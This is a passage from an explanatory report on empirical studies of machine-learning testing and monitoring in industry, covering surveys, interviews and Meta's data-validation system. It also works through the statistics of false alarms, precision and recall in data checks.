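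The respondents and the projects also represent different kinds of work. Most respondents worked at companies, whose code is usually private, while 47% of the 146 public projects were general-purpose tools for data science and ML. A bank might test whether its loan model gives the same answer when an applicant's name changes, but that test would not appear on GitHub. The researchers' search would also miss informal trials. The questionnaire described each technique briefly and defined testing broadly, so someone who had rotated a photo in a notebook to see if the label changed could fairly report using a metamorphic test.

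Some respondents may have overstated what they do. They were paid, they had to report knowledge of ML testing to qualify, and nobody tested their skills. But they didn't claim to know everything, as only 33 said they were familiar with Giskard, a specialized ML testing tool that was also absent from the projects' test files.

The study can't show how much each of these explanations contributes. Its clearest result is that few test files in public projects are mainly adversarial. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reports a similar result for newer software. Tests for adversarial input, extreme values and failures across several steps were rare in 157 open-source projects that build agents on language models. Neither result shows how often companies run adversarial tests on private systems.

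### The obstacles respondents named

Cannavale and colleagues also asked their 100 respondents how much they agreed with eight statements about the difficulty of testing ML systems. Respondents agreed most often (78%) that exhaustive or in-depth testing takes a lot of computing power, and almost as often (77%) that clear, reliable test oracles are lacking. Smaller majorities saw problems in models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks (72%), in balancing accuracy, robustness and fairness (69%), and in results that vary between runs (59%).

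The researchers took these statements from earlier academic work, so respondents were judging a list of known problems, not explaining why they had left out a particular test. Almost any programmer could agree that exhaustive testing takes a lot of resources, but that doesn't explain why a team has no test that changes an account number and compares the churn scores before and after. Such a test would need very little computing power. The answer about oracles is more surprising given how few metamorphic tests there were, since these can partly replace an oracle.

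Survey respondents who seldom used specialized testing tools could give more than one reason. The most common was a preference for custom checks with familiar tools (40%), followed by a poor fit with their existing software (36%), a lack of organizational support (34%) and the effort or cost of integration (30%). Only 18% said they didn't know of suitable tools.

These answers fit the code, where developers mostly wrote their own tests with general-purpose libraries. The paper's abstract also uses the effort of integration and poor fit to explain why advanced techniques are rare. But the question was only about tools, and the GluonNLP developers wrote a metamorphic test without a specialized one. A team may therefore use a technique after rejecting a specialized tool for it, or skip the technique without ever having considered the tool.

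In written comments, one respondent mentioned the hours developers spend designing, building, integrating and evaluating tests, and another described pressure from stakeholders who expect "a clear pass/fail result".

### What the code leaves out

Researchers in these studies read test files without running them, so a test marked to be skipped can count the same as one that runs every night. Openja and colleagues used each project's latest stable release, so they could not distinguish a test that developers had already deleted from one they had never written.

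Manual checks usually leave no test file. If the streaming company's analyst compares this Monday's churn scores with last Monday's, the only record may be an email. A company can also publish a model's code without releasing the data, the live system or the tests for either. Cannavale and colleagues note that testing is often stricter in safety-critical industries such as car-making, where most code is not public.

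Nor would these studies notice that a team had muted a check's alerts, since the code of the check usually stays the same.

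## What the Microsoft studies found

Researchers usually learn about private code and manual checks by asking the people involved. Microsoft researchers did this in two studies inside the company and took part in a third that covered several companies. All three collected descriptions of how people test and what they find difficult. Neither of the studies inside Microsoft measured how often teams skip or disable particular checks, and the main findings of the third include no such figure. All three predate most products built on large language models.

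### How data scientists check their results

*Data Scientists in Software Teams* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of Microsoft employees that drew 793 replies from 2,397 invitations (33%). Nearly three quarters of the respondents were found through mailing lists on data science or machine learning rather than by job title. Many of these were software engineers or program managers who analysed data as part of another job. Only 51% of all respondents built predictive models, so some of the answers concern reports for managers rather than ML systems.

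The survey's two questions about correctness asked how people ensured that their input data were correct and how they ensured high confidence in their results. The questionnaire, which appears in Microsoft Research's *Appendix to Everything You Wanted to Know About Data Scientists* (2016), gave respondents a blank box for each answer, with no list of checks to tick. The researchers then used card sorting, which means putting each answer on a card, grouping similar cards and naming the groups afterwards. Open-ended questions can reveal practices that the researchers had not thought of, but they cannot show how common a practice is, because someone who checks column types every day may not think to mention it.

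Many respondents described comparing one data source with another, or new results with historical ones, and looking into the differences. Some asked colleagues to review their logic, much as programmers review each other's code, or brought in people who knew the subject. A comparison can still mislead. If the streaming company has two tables of login dates from the same faulty log, the tables will agree even though both are wrong.

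Respondents also plotted their data, checked that columns had the right type and format, and reran analyses to see whether they got the same result. Rerunning can expose a step that fails intermittently, but it won't expose an error that occurs every time, such as a script counting some subscribers twice. It also takes time, and respondents complained elsewhere in the survey about long running times and queues.

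One respondent described checking how groups of data relate to each other. If 20% of customers download a product from one source but 80% of activated licence keys come from it, neither figure looks odd alone, but together they mean that either the data are wrong or customers are doing something the team doesn't understand. As with a drift alert, someone has to find out which.

Software companies can also create test data by using their own products, which Kim and colleagues call "dogfood simulation", after the industry phrase "eating your own dog food". An analyst at the streaming company could log in with a test account on 3 March and later confirm that the subscriber table shows that date. The analyst knows the right answer without waiting for anyone to renew. This tests the logging and the code that computes "days since last login", but not the quality of the churn score.

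The paper compares groups of respondents but gives no overall percentage for any of these checks. Kim and colleagues sorted 532 people into groups by how each person divided their working time. For example, 16% of "data shapers", who spend about half their time preparing and analysing data, mentioned the need for answers labelled by humans, against 4% of other respondents. There were only 33 data shapers, so 16% is about five people. Kim and colleagues made many such comparisons and warn that some of the differences may be due to chance.

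Respondents regarded validation as a major challenge. One wanted more testing of models and routine peer review. Others complained that colleagues expected them to fix poor data that they had not collected, much as some Google teams had relied on their neighbours to notice problems. Documentation was often missing or out of date, so these respondents had to ask the people who collected the data what it meant. An analyst who doesn't know what a column means can hardly write a check for its allowed values.

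The closest the questionnaire came to asking about missing tests was to ask respondents how much they agreed that many big data applications are hard to debug because they lack predefined tests. The paper does not report their answers.

### Practices on teams that build AI products

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) is a study of Microsoft teams that put machine learning into products such as search engines and voice assistants. The researchers first interviewed 14 people, nine of them managers. They chose to start with teams that had long used machine learning or relied on it heavily, so the interviews probably reflect better practice than was usual at Microsoft.

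They then wrote a survey based on the interviews, sent it to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and received 551 replies. The paper gives the response rate as 13.6%, but 551 out of 4,195 is 13.1%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the findings, but the low response rate could, because people with a practice to recommend or a complaint to make may have been more likely to reply.

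Microsoft Research's questionnaire, *Software Engineering and AI*, used open questions to ask teams what challenges they faced, what "dream tool" would help them and which of their practices other teams might want to know about. Two to four researchers sorted the answers to each question, and the whole group reviewed the result. The researchers then used their judgement to choose which challenges to highlight. The paper therefore describes practices that respondents thought worth mentioning and the researchers thought important, and these may not be typical of Microsoft.

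Teams built test sets that captured what their models should do. For the churn model, such a set might include students who cancel every summer and return in the autumn, even if a random sample would contain few of them. Some teams also used scorecards with several metrics for each experiment. A scorecard could show that a new churn model is more accurate overall but finds fewer leavers among subscribers who renew by hand.

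Teams also ran trial releases, which Microsoft staff call flights. One team recorded how long each flight had run and how it scored. Some teams tried several changes in one flight. If the streaming company released a new model and a new discount together to a small group, it could learn whether the combination worked, but not which of the two had changed the number of renewals.

Teams also had people look at the results. One respondent's team read through individual errors to work out why a model did badly on a certain category. At the streaming company, a scorecard might show that the model did badly on student plans, and someone who read 20 of the wrong predictions might find that the subscriber table records a summer pause as a cancellation. For sensitive kinds of data, some teams also had people do the evaluation.

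The paper has less on data checks, although respondents named problems with data more often than any other challenge. Amershi and colleagues observe that datasets rarely come with an explicit description of their columns and the usual spread of values, and that the structure of the data can change many times a day. An automated data check needs such a description, and someone has to update the description after each change. One respondent's team labelled every model with the data used to train it, and every dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. These labels help a team trace a bad prediction back to its data, but they don't detect errors.

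One part of the survey could have come closer to measuring how widely teams evaluate and monitor their models. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements about an activity on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements included that the team did the activity consistently and that it did so mostly in an automated way. Amershi and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a "maturity index":

maturity index = (sum of the six ratings) ÷ 6

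The index correlated with respondents' ratings of how effective their team's practices were, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.76 depending on the activity. The same people gave both ratings, though, so someone proud of their team would have given higher ratings on both.

The paper does not report the average index for model evaluation or monitoring. Those averages would describe an unusual group anyway, because each person rated only the two activities that took up most of their time. Someone whose team never monitored its models would probably not have seen the questions about monitoring.

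### Why experienced staff name evaluation more often

Amershi and colleagues also split 308 respondents into three groups of about equal size by years of experience with AI. They ranked the challenges in each group by how often respondents named them. The table gives the ranks for six challenges, where 1 is the most frequent.

| Challenge | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
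| Data availability, collection, cleaning and management | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Education and training | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Integrating AI into larger systems | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| AI tools | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Scale | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Model evolution, evaluation and deployment | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Model evolution, evaluation and deployment ranked 15th among the challenges named by the least experienced group and 4th among those named by the most experienced. The most experienced group also named it almost four times as often as the least experienced, so its rise is not explained only by other challenges, such as education, dropping in the ranking.

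The ranks may be based on few mentions. Each group had only about 100 people, and in the least experienced group four challenges tied for fifth place, which is unlikely if each had dozens of mentions. The category also combines three activities, so the increase could come entirely from deployment, with no change in how many people found evaluation difficult.

Amershi and colleagues think it very likely that experienced people get harder engineering tasks than beginners. This is plausible, and the survey could test it because respondents reported how many hours a week they spent on evaluation, deployment and monitoring. If the explanation is right, experienced people should have spent more hours on these activities, and the gap between the groups should be smaller among people with similar hours. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

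Experienced people may also work on older teams. A team still building its first churn model doesn't yet have the problems of updating a released version or comparing it with a new one. A beginner who joined an older team would face them, whatever tasks the manager assigned. Amershi and colleagues ran a regression that could help separate these explanations. It estimated how each challenge related to personal AI experience, holding constant the team's AI experience, total work experience, the number of AI projects and formal education. They report five significant relationships, and none involves evaluation.

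Personal experience may still have an effect, because experienced people tend to be on experienced teams, and factors that rise together are hard to separate in a regression. But the result for tools supports the idea that the team matters. Complaints about tools also rose steeply with personal experience in the ranking, yet the regression linked them to the team's experience.

The regression results are uncertain. One challenge came 21st in the middle group, so the researchers ranked at least 21. If they tested all of these against five factors, they tested more than 100 relationships, and chance would make about five of them significant at the usual 5% level. The link between tools and team experience is the least likely to be a fluke, with a p-value below 0.001.

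Another possibility is that beginners have the same problems but don't recognize them. Someone who has never seen a model fail after release may think that a good test score proves the model works. Wan and colleagues found that ML developers trust good test results less than other programmers do, which gives this some support. Serban and colleagues found that experienced teams adopted more practices, so those teams may also name more difficulties because they attempt more checks.

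If beginners don't mention evaluation because managers give it to senior staff, their silence is harmless, since someone else is doing the work. But if they don't notice the problem, a team of beginners may leave out a check without deciding to. The survey compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether individuals worry more about evaluation as the years pass.

### Test data, test runs and results at several companies

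For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (2022), Li, Guo and colleagues looked beyond Microsoft, collecting 87 survey responses and interviewing seven senior practitioners who worked on different ML systems at well-known IT companies. They organized their findings around collecting test data, running the tests and analysing the results.

Practitioners collected test data in different ways for the model, the data and the code, and each had its own difficulties. The streaming company, for example, needs separate test data for each. To test the model, it needs data on past subscribers whose renewal decisions it already knows, so it has to wait for real customers to decide. To test a data check, it needs broken files, such as one full of −1 values, and may have to make them itself. To test the code that counts days since the last login, it needs only a few invented dates, and a programmer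 can work out the right answers by hand.

Running the tests posed two main problems. One was entanglement, where changing one part of a system alters how another part behaves. Suppose the streaming company has a second model that guesses each subscriber's favourite genre, and the churn model uses that guess as an input. When another team retrains the genre model, the churn scores change even though nobody has touched the churn model. A test of either model alone could pass while the combination gets worse, so the company would have to test both together after changing either.

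Amershi and colleagues describe the same problem at Microsoft. Improving one model can make a whole system worse, because the other parts are still tuned to the old version's behaviour. Teams that built separate models therefore had to work closely together, even if they kept their code separate. Nahar and colleagues also list entanglement among the challenges in their summary of 50 studies, along with undocumented dependencies on data and tools. Another review, *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), reports that entangled components make tests hard to run efficiently and that collecting test data is laborious. Reviews repeat what earlier papers found, so this one may not be independent support for Li and colleagues.

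The other problem was regression in model performance, meaning that a new version does worse than the old one. (This is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name.) An ordinary regression test fails if any answer that used to be right is now wrong, and few retrained models could meet that standard. Suppose the old churn model was right about 900 of 1,000 past subscribers. The new one corrects 40 of the old model's mistakes but gets 30 subscribers wrong that the old one got right, so the total rises to 910. The new model would pass a test of overall accuracy, but it would fail 30 cases in a test that repeated the old ones one by one.

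The company then has to decide whether those 30 matter. They may be scattered at random, or they may all be students. Amershi and colleagues warn that these new mistakes can break other parts of a system that rely on the old model's answers. A strict case-by-case test would block almost every update, and a team that found this too restrictive might drop the test. Li and colleagues do not report in their main findings how often teams do this.

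Practitioners judged results mainly by metrics, and added qualitative assessments based on their own experience. This resembles the scorecards and spot checks at Microsoft, so the combination is probably not unique to one company, although seven senior interviewees are likely to value experience. This kind of judgement is also easy to lose. If the only analyst at the streaming company who knows what the churn scores should look like in September takes another job, the check may stop without anyone deciding to drop it.

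## What ML engineers say about releasing and monitoring models

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 engineers who keep models running after release. It came closer to covering what engineers do once a check starts sending alerts than the two surveys inside Microsoft, which asked people how they test but not how they respond to alerts. An earlier paper on the same interviews, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), quotes some of the engineers at greater length.

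The researchers recruited in six rounds during the 2021–22 academic year. They began with their professional contacts, which gave them too many people from large companies and the west coast of the United States. In later rounds they advertised in online communities and looked for people at smaller companies. The final group had 18 engineers, six each from small, medium and large companies, who worked on products ranging from self-driving cars to banking. Sixteen were in the United States, and all had at least five years' experience.

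Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered how the engineer built, evaluated, released, monitored and repaired models. The interviewers used grounded theory, a method in which researchers label passages of the transcripts, group the labels into themes, and use the themes found so far to decide whom to interview next. The main themes had emerged by the 16th interview, and the last two interviews confirmed them.

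### Releasing a model in stages

Shankar and colleagues found that engineers reviewed evaluation results and approved each step themselves, although the researchers had expected evaluation and release to be largely automatic. Ten of the 18 engineers described releasing models in stages, usually one to four. The streaming company might first test a new churn model on stored records. In the next step, called a shadow stage, the model would score live subscribers while staff still saw only the old model's scores. The company could then use the new scores for 1% of subscribers, and later for everyone.

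A shadow stage can show that two models disagree, but not how people would react to the new one. Users can't click on a recommendation they never see, and the streaming company can't learn whether a discount would have kept a subscriber whom only the new model flagged.

Staged release is also slow. A manager at a large advertising company said that trying one new idea took over three months. An engineer who worked on recommendations had to drop a promising experiment because, while it was running, the company changed its priorities and with them its measure of success.

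Eight engineers stressed judging models by product metrics, such as clicks or the share of customers who leave, not just accuracy. At a company that makes website-building software, a new model went to all users only if significantly more people subscribed. The team can justify that threshold in a way it couldn't with an accuracy score. An average can still hide harm to important customers, so a cloud computing company had fixed rules to protect some of them, including hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic.

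Ten engineers said that after failures in live use, they updated their validation sets, the records they use to judge a new model. At a small language-processing company, every failed prediction went into a queue that three people reviewed once a week. Analysts then collected similar examples for future tests.

A validation set that keeps changing makes it harder to compare models. At a retail company, every engineer working on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation notebook, so they disagreed about which models were good enough to release. The company responded by standardizing its evaluation scripts.

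Four engineers said that reviewing each other's code wasn't very useful, but they did it because it is standard practice in software. One of them, a manager at a self-driving car company, also described a serious bug that only a reviewer had caught. A code change had swapped two variables, but accuracy in training was still high, and the manager could think of no other way the team would have found the bug.

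### Alerts that engineers ignore

Nine engineers said they continuously monitored their models' input data and predictions. They set hard limits on the values in a column, measured the share of fields that were filled in, and ran schema checks, which confirm that the expected columns are present and hold the right type of data. One engineer gave the example of a dataset that should cover 50 states but contains only 40. Each row could be valid, so limits on single values wouldn't reveal the missing states.

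The engineers found simple checks like these useful, but choosing limits for less obvious problems was harder. An engineer at a cloud computing company said that nobody knows how to set the values that trigger an alert, and that companies now employ people to keep evaluating their models.

The number of checks makes this worse. As Shankar and colleagues point out, a team that places alerts on every column has a high chance that at least one will go off. If each of *m* independent checks has a probability *p* of a false alarm on a given day, then:

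chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

If the streaming company runs two checks on each of 50 columns, and each check raises a false alarm on one day in 100, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This assumes the checks are independent. Real checks are not, since a public holiday could set off 20 at once. False alarms would then occur on fewer days, but there would be more of them on each of those days.

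The engineer who worked on recommendations said that people typically ignore most alerts, and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action. Only one alert in years had been serious enough to get someone up at night. Some of the 90% may have pointed to real problems that could wait, so the guess doesn't mean that the alerts had a precision of 10%.

Some companies were trying to reduce the number of alerts. A cybersecurity company was rewriting its rules to flag only events worth fixing. The advertising company had built a tool that used engineers' past responses to decide which alerts to show. The tool did not learn from which alerts were right, so if tired engineers had ignored a real problem several times, it might hide the next alert about it.

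Both papers report that too many false alarms led engineers to silence alerts, which could make them miss a real drop in performance. But neither paper quotes anyone who had silenced an alert or gives the number who had. The quotations describe people ignoring alerts, feeling overwhelmed by them or trying to improve them.

In the 2024 paper, however, Shankar and colleagues found that experienced engineers preferred to look through alerts and filter them themselves rather than mute them or reduce their number. An engineer who knows a system well can learn something even from a false alarm. For example, the streaming company's alert on payment methods might go off every January because many people redeem gift cards then. An engineer who knows this can ignore the alert, but would be suspicious if it didn't go off, because the payment data might have stopped updating.

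New engineers don't know these patterns. The manager at the advertising company said that new hires panicked during their first two on-call shifts, when one engineer has to respond to every alert for a week or two. The company therefore had them shadow a colleague first. This is one manager's account, and the study included no beginners to compare with its experienced engineers.

### When the author of a check leaves

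Five engineers described staff turnover as a problem for data checks. Suppose an engineer at the streaming company set an upper limit of 400 on "days since last login" because the company deletes accounts after 400 days without use. The engineer leaves, the company starts keeping accounts longer, and the check raises alerts every night. A successor who doesn't know where the 400 came from can't tell whether to fix the data, raise the limit or delete the check.

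Some engineers had tried to avoid this problem by using commercial services that monitor data without hand-written limits. Two complained that they couldn't interpret the statistics or act on them. One, who worked in finance, tracked such measures partly to have an explanation ready if someone asked why performance had dropped. He or she doubted that the measures could prevent a drop.

Lost knowledge about models also makes them harder to check. The engineer at the website-building company said that some of its models were old and poorly documented, so it was hard to form strong expectations about what they should do.

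Engineers were more reluctant to remove rules that act on a model's output than to mute alerts. A team with a customer-service chatbot blocked any reply that contained a time, because the model would make up opening hours. Such filters built up over the years, and the engineer who worked on recommendations thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Teams keep filters they no longer need and mute alerts they might need, perhaps because removing a filter can change what customers see straight away, while muting an alert has no visible effect until something goes wrong.

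Seven engineers had a different reason not to worry about gradual changes in their data. They retrained their models often, and the cybersecurity company did so every day. Retraining can keep a model up to date with customers' habits, but it doesn't protect against broken data. In the Google outage, error codes of −1 replaced real values and got into the model through retraining.

### What 18 interviews can establish

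The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and that engineers have reasons for them. Even a fairly rare practice is likely to turn up. If one engineer in ten had a habit, a random group of 18 engineers would include at least one who had it about 85% of the time (1 − 0.9^18).

The interviews provide much less evidence about how common a practice is. Five of the 18 engineers (28%) brought up turnover. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and this sample wasn't random. The other 13 may have had the same problem without mentioning it. The published questions cover whether engineers track their models' performance and how they learn of bugs, but not whether they have ever muted an alert.

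The findings depend heavily on what came up in conversation. The researchers used 600 different labels, and the most widespread, for changes in data, applied to only 10 of the 18 transcripts. They also wanted to design better tools for monitoring and debugging, which may have drawn their attention to problems that tools could solve. Evidence from live systems, such as a report on alerts that staff at Meta abandoned, is better for measuring how often alerts go unused.

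### Interviews in 16 Finnish organisations

*Practices and Infrastructures for Machine Learning Systems* (Muiruri, Lwakatare and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with 23 practitioners at 16 organisations in Finland, conducted in March and April 2021. The researchers approached 37 organisations and included only those with a model in production.

These organisations could usually check numerical data automatically, but images, speech and text tended to need a person to check them. For example, someone had to confirm that a box drawn around an object in a photo contained the object. One media company left responsibility for the quality of purchased data to the supplier.

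Three organisations ran small amounts of data through the whole process from input to prediction, but Muiruri and colleagues conclude that extensive tests of this kind were lacking. This fits the results at Google, where few teams had an integration test.

Organisations most commonly monitored the computers their models ran on, including memory and processor use. This can reveal that a model is slow or has stopped, but not that its predictions have got worse. Some organisations monitored accuracy. A company that transcribes medical speech counted the corrections each transcript needed, which gave it something close to ground truth soon after each prediction.

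Privacy law was another obstacle to monitoring. When European data protection rules prevented an organisation from saving a model's inputs, engineers struggled to tell whether those inputs had changed. Better thresholds or more staff time would not solve this problem.

Muiruri and colleagues don't mention false alarms or muted alerts, but they may not have asked about them, so this is weak evidence that the Finnish teams had no such trouble. Their table of tools is also hard to interpret, because it lists no monitoring tool for seven of the 16 organisations, yet the article says one of those seven closely monitored how quickly its model responded.

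In the Finnish study by Muiruri and colleagues, smaller and younger organisations found it easier to adopt good practices, and some teams with little experience had adopted many of them. This differs from the finding by Serban and colleagues that larger and more experienced teams adopt more practices. Muiruri and colleagues attribute the difference between organisations to the old systems and processes that established companies have to work around. The study covered only 16 organisations, so this is a possible explanation rather than a measured effect.

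### Deciding whether a vision model is ready

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) studied the decision to release a model, but not what happens afterwards. They asked 18 practitioners to imagine that an intern had built a model that recognizes rooms in photos to help blind people. The practitioners saw the model's accuracy, a table of which rooms it confused and some example images. They then had to say whether it was ready and how they would investigate it.

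The researchers had planted problems in the scenario. The intern had collected training photos from the web, where rooms look tidy and well lit, while blind users would take their own photos at home. The examples also hinted that the model might rely on irrelevant objects. For instance, if every living room in the training data contained a television, the model could learn to recognize the television instead of the room.

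Most participants focused on the errors visible in the accuracy figures. Only two worried about how the model would perform on naturally different photos, such as darker ones. About three quarters of the participants with at least moderate experience of vision models discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

Participants also disagreed about how accurate the model had to be, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another. One wanted more than 95% because blind people's safety was at stake. Others would have judged it against existing models or against how often people disagree about the same photos, or left the decision to the business.

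Only three participants tested their explanations for an error before trying to fix it. One suspected that the model recognized kitchens by the colour white, and would have covered everything that wasn't white in the photo to see whether the model became more confident. The rest of the participants mostly changed the data or the model and checked whether the results improved, which can raise accuracy without showing what was wrong.

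Balayn and colleagues found that participants hardly used the testing and debugging tools researchers have developed, mainly because they didn't know about them. Relatively few of Cannavale and colleagues' respondents gave this reason, but that survey excluded people who didn't know about ML testing. People may also underestimate how many tools they have never heard of.

Since the model was imaginary, the participants had no deadline, false alarms or old checks to deal with. They most likely left out checks because they hadn't thought of them or didn't consider them important. They might be more careful with a real model, or less careful if a release were due soon.

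### Findings that recur across 50 studies

The meta-summary by Nahar and colleagues combines 50 interview and survey studies published up to 2022, and can show which of these difficulties other researchers have also found. Forty-three of the studies reported how many people took part, for a total of 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses. Some people may have taken part in more than one study.

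Nahar and colleagues extracted 520 passages about challenges, grouped similar ones and counted how many studies reported each challenge. The table shows the counts for testing and monitoring, and whether each count includes the 2022 paper by Shankar and colleagues and an earlier version of the Finnish study.

| Challenge | Studies out of 50 | Includes Shankar and colleagues | Includes Muiruri and colleagues |
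|---|---|---|---|
| Models are hard to test because they have no specification | 19 | Yes | No |
| Data quality is hard to ensure, and tools give too little support | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Teams consider monitoring and future changes only late, after launch | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| No standard way to assess fairness, security or safety | 9 | No | No |
| Teams often neglect tests of the whole system | 8 | No | No |
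| Teams lack support for detecting differences between training and live data | 7 | Yes | No |
| Teams often don't test or monitor models in production | 5 | Yes | No |

The first three challenges would still be common without these two papers. Data quality, for example, would appear in 15 studies. The Finnish finding adds to the eight studies on whole-system tests, so that evidence is stronger than the count alone shows. *Faulty or Ready?* came out too late to be included in the meta-summary, so its participants' trouble with setting a standard is separate evidence for the first row.

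The table counts studies rather than teams, and the studies addressed different questions. A study of fairness is unlikely to cover alerts, so Nahar and colleagues warn that a challenge may exist even where a study doesn't mention it. The last row therefore doesn't mean that only 10% of teams fail to monitor their models.

Summaries can also make a finding look broader than it was. Nahar and colleagues write that practitioners see no surefire way to detect when a live model is underperforming, citing only the 2022 paper by Shankar and colleagues. In that paper, only one person says this, the manager at the self-driving car company.

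Nahar and colleagues do not list muted alerts among the challenges in their meta-summary, although Shankar and colleagues say the engineers they interviewed discussed false alarms more than any other problem. Perhaps few of the other 49 studies asked about on-call work, where the problem mainly arises. The meta-summary supports the engineers' complaints about data quality and missing specifications, but this report's only evidence that false alarms lead people to mute alerts comes from one set of 18 interviews.

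## False alarms in deployed data validation systems

Engineers at Meta silenced a set of data alerts and later abandoned them. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes what went wrong and the system Meta built as a replacement. Shreya Shankar also led the interview study in which engineers complained about false alarms, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. But this paper covers a particular check at a named company, where two of its four authors worked.

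### The alert that Meta's engineers silenced

Meta retrains its models every few hours or days on the newest data. A new version replaces the old one if it does well on records held out from training. This test misses many data faults because the held-out records usually contain the same faults. If a release of the Facebook app had no working sound, for example, features that depend on sound would be wrong in both sets of records. The model would learn from these errors, and its predictions could get worse once the company fixed the sound.

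Meta wanted data checks that could stop a retrained model from going into use. Such checks can let broken models through if they block too few, or leave users with an outdated model if they block too many.

At first, the company encouraged engineers to monitor completeness, the share of a feature's values that are not missing. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call got an alert. This caused too many false alarms, so engineers silenced the alerts. Some found that adjusting the limit by hand improved precision, but it took a lot of work, and they eventually abandoned the method.

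When an alert went off, values really had gone missing, but a model with tens of thousands of features can often perform well without one of them. Suppose the streaming company records a gift card balance for 2% of its subscribers. If that share falls to 1.3%, completeness has dropped by 35%, but the churn scores might hardly change. Many of Meta's features also rise and fall together, so one harmless change could set off many alerts.

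Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues base their account on informal interviews with engineers at Meta. They don't report how many alerts there were, what share were false or how many engineers silenced them. In a conference version, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), they leave out the company's name and say that engineers had to tune the limits by hand and eventually abandoned the tool. The effects of false alarms and upkeep are hard to separate because engineers were tuning the limits to get rid of false alarms.

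### How many alerts chance alone produces

A fixed limit like 30% ignores how much each feature normally varies. A common alternative is to set the limits from recent data:

limits = average of the last 7 days ± 3 × standard deviation of the last 7 days

The standard deviation measures how far the daily values typically lie from their average, so features whose values vary more get wider limits.

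Even so, a team with many features would get false alarms every day. Suppose it has 10,000 features and checks one number for each, such as its completeness. Assume that each number follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), that the team knows its true average and standard deviation, and that nothing is broken. The chance that a value falls more than three standard deviations from the average is 0.27%, so:

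10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a day

This average holds even if the features aren't independent.

The team doesn't know the true average and standard deviation, however, and seven days give only a rough estimate. Sometimes the seven values happen to lie close together, and then an ordinary eighth value looks extreme. If the values vary independently from day to day, the false-alarm rate follows from a standard result:

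1. The gap between the new value and the seven-day average has a variance of σ² × (1 + 1/7), where σ is the true standard deviation. The extra seventh comes from the error in the average.
2. Divided by s × √(8/7), where s is the estimated standard deviation, the gap follows a t distribution with six degrees of freedom. This resembles a bell curve but has more extreme values.
3. The rule raises an alert when the gap exceeds 3s, which is the same as a t value beyond 3 ÷ √(8/7), or about 2.81.
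4. The chance of this is 3.1%, and 10,000 × 0.031 gives about 310 false alarms a day.

This assumes that the team calculates s by dividing by six, as statisticians usually do with seven values. Some software divides by seven by default, which makes the limits narrower and raises the figure to about 410.

Real data can cause more false alarms than the calculation suggests, because they have patterns that it leaves out. A seven-day window contains only one Saturday, so if people listen to much more music on Saturdays, the next Saturday may look unusual again.

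### What a higher threshold costs

Widening the limits reduces false alarms but also misses more faults. Suppose ten of the 10,000 features break on the same day, and each fault moves its feature's number by four standard deviations. Like the simpler calculation, the table assumes that the team knows the true averages and standard deviations.

| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms that day | Recall | Precision |
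|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 455 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 27 | 84% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.006 | 16% | More than 99% |

Raising the limit from three to four standard deviations removes nearly all the false alarms but leaves half the broken features undetected. A limit of four would almost never miss a larger fault that moved the number by eight standard deviations.

With only seven days of history, a team needs much wider limits to avoid false alarms, which makes real errors harder to detect. To get one false alarm a day from 10,000 features, a team could set its limit at 3.9 standard deviations if it knew each feature's true mean and standard deviation, but would need about 9.7 if it estimated them from seven days of data. More history would help, but older data may describe a period when customers behaved differently.

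### Why most alerts can be false

An engineer who gets an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. This depends on the base rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that raise an alert:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose a team checks 10,000 files, of which 1% are broken. The check catches 90% of the broken files and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It raises 90 alerts for the 100 broken files and 495 for the 9,900 sound files. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real.

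Here, 85% of the alerts are false, even though only 5% of the valid files trigger an alert. There are so many valid files that 5% of them outnumber the broken files.

Catching every broken file would raise precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%. For half of the alerts to be real, the check could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of the valid files.

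A team may have good reason to silence such a check. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the team would spend 97.5 hours on the 585 alerts to find 90 broken files, or about 65 minutes per file. That may be worthwhile for a model whose predictions would be ruined for a week by a broken file, but not for one that works just as well without the file.

### How GATE works

Meta's engineers asked for a minimum recall, since a system that missed most failures would be useless. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues inferred that the engineers also needed a minimum precision, because they would stop paying attention to alerts if too many were false.

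The researchers first adapted several existing methods. One measured how far completeness had dropped from its seven-day average. The best limit for this drop varied greatly between datasets, but engineers preferred to use the same limit for every feature. This caused many false alarms, and they spent several months tuning the limit. Other methods counted standard deviations or compared the whole distribution of a feature's values with its recent past. These also produced too many false alarms when the researchers required high recall.

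They then built GATE, which judges a whole day's data at once. It works in four steps.

1. **Summarise the day.** For each feature, GATE calculates six numbers: completeness, average, standard deviation, number of different values, share of the most common value, and how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It needs only these summaries afterwards, which matters because one day's data can take up several petabytes (millions of gigabytes).
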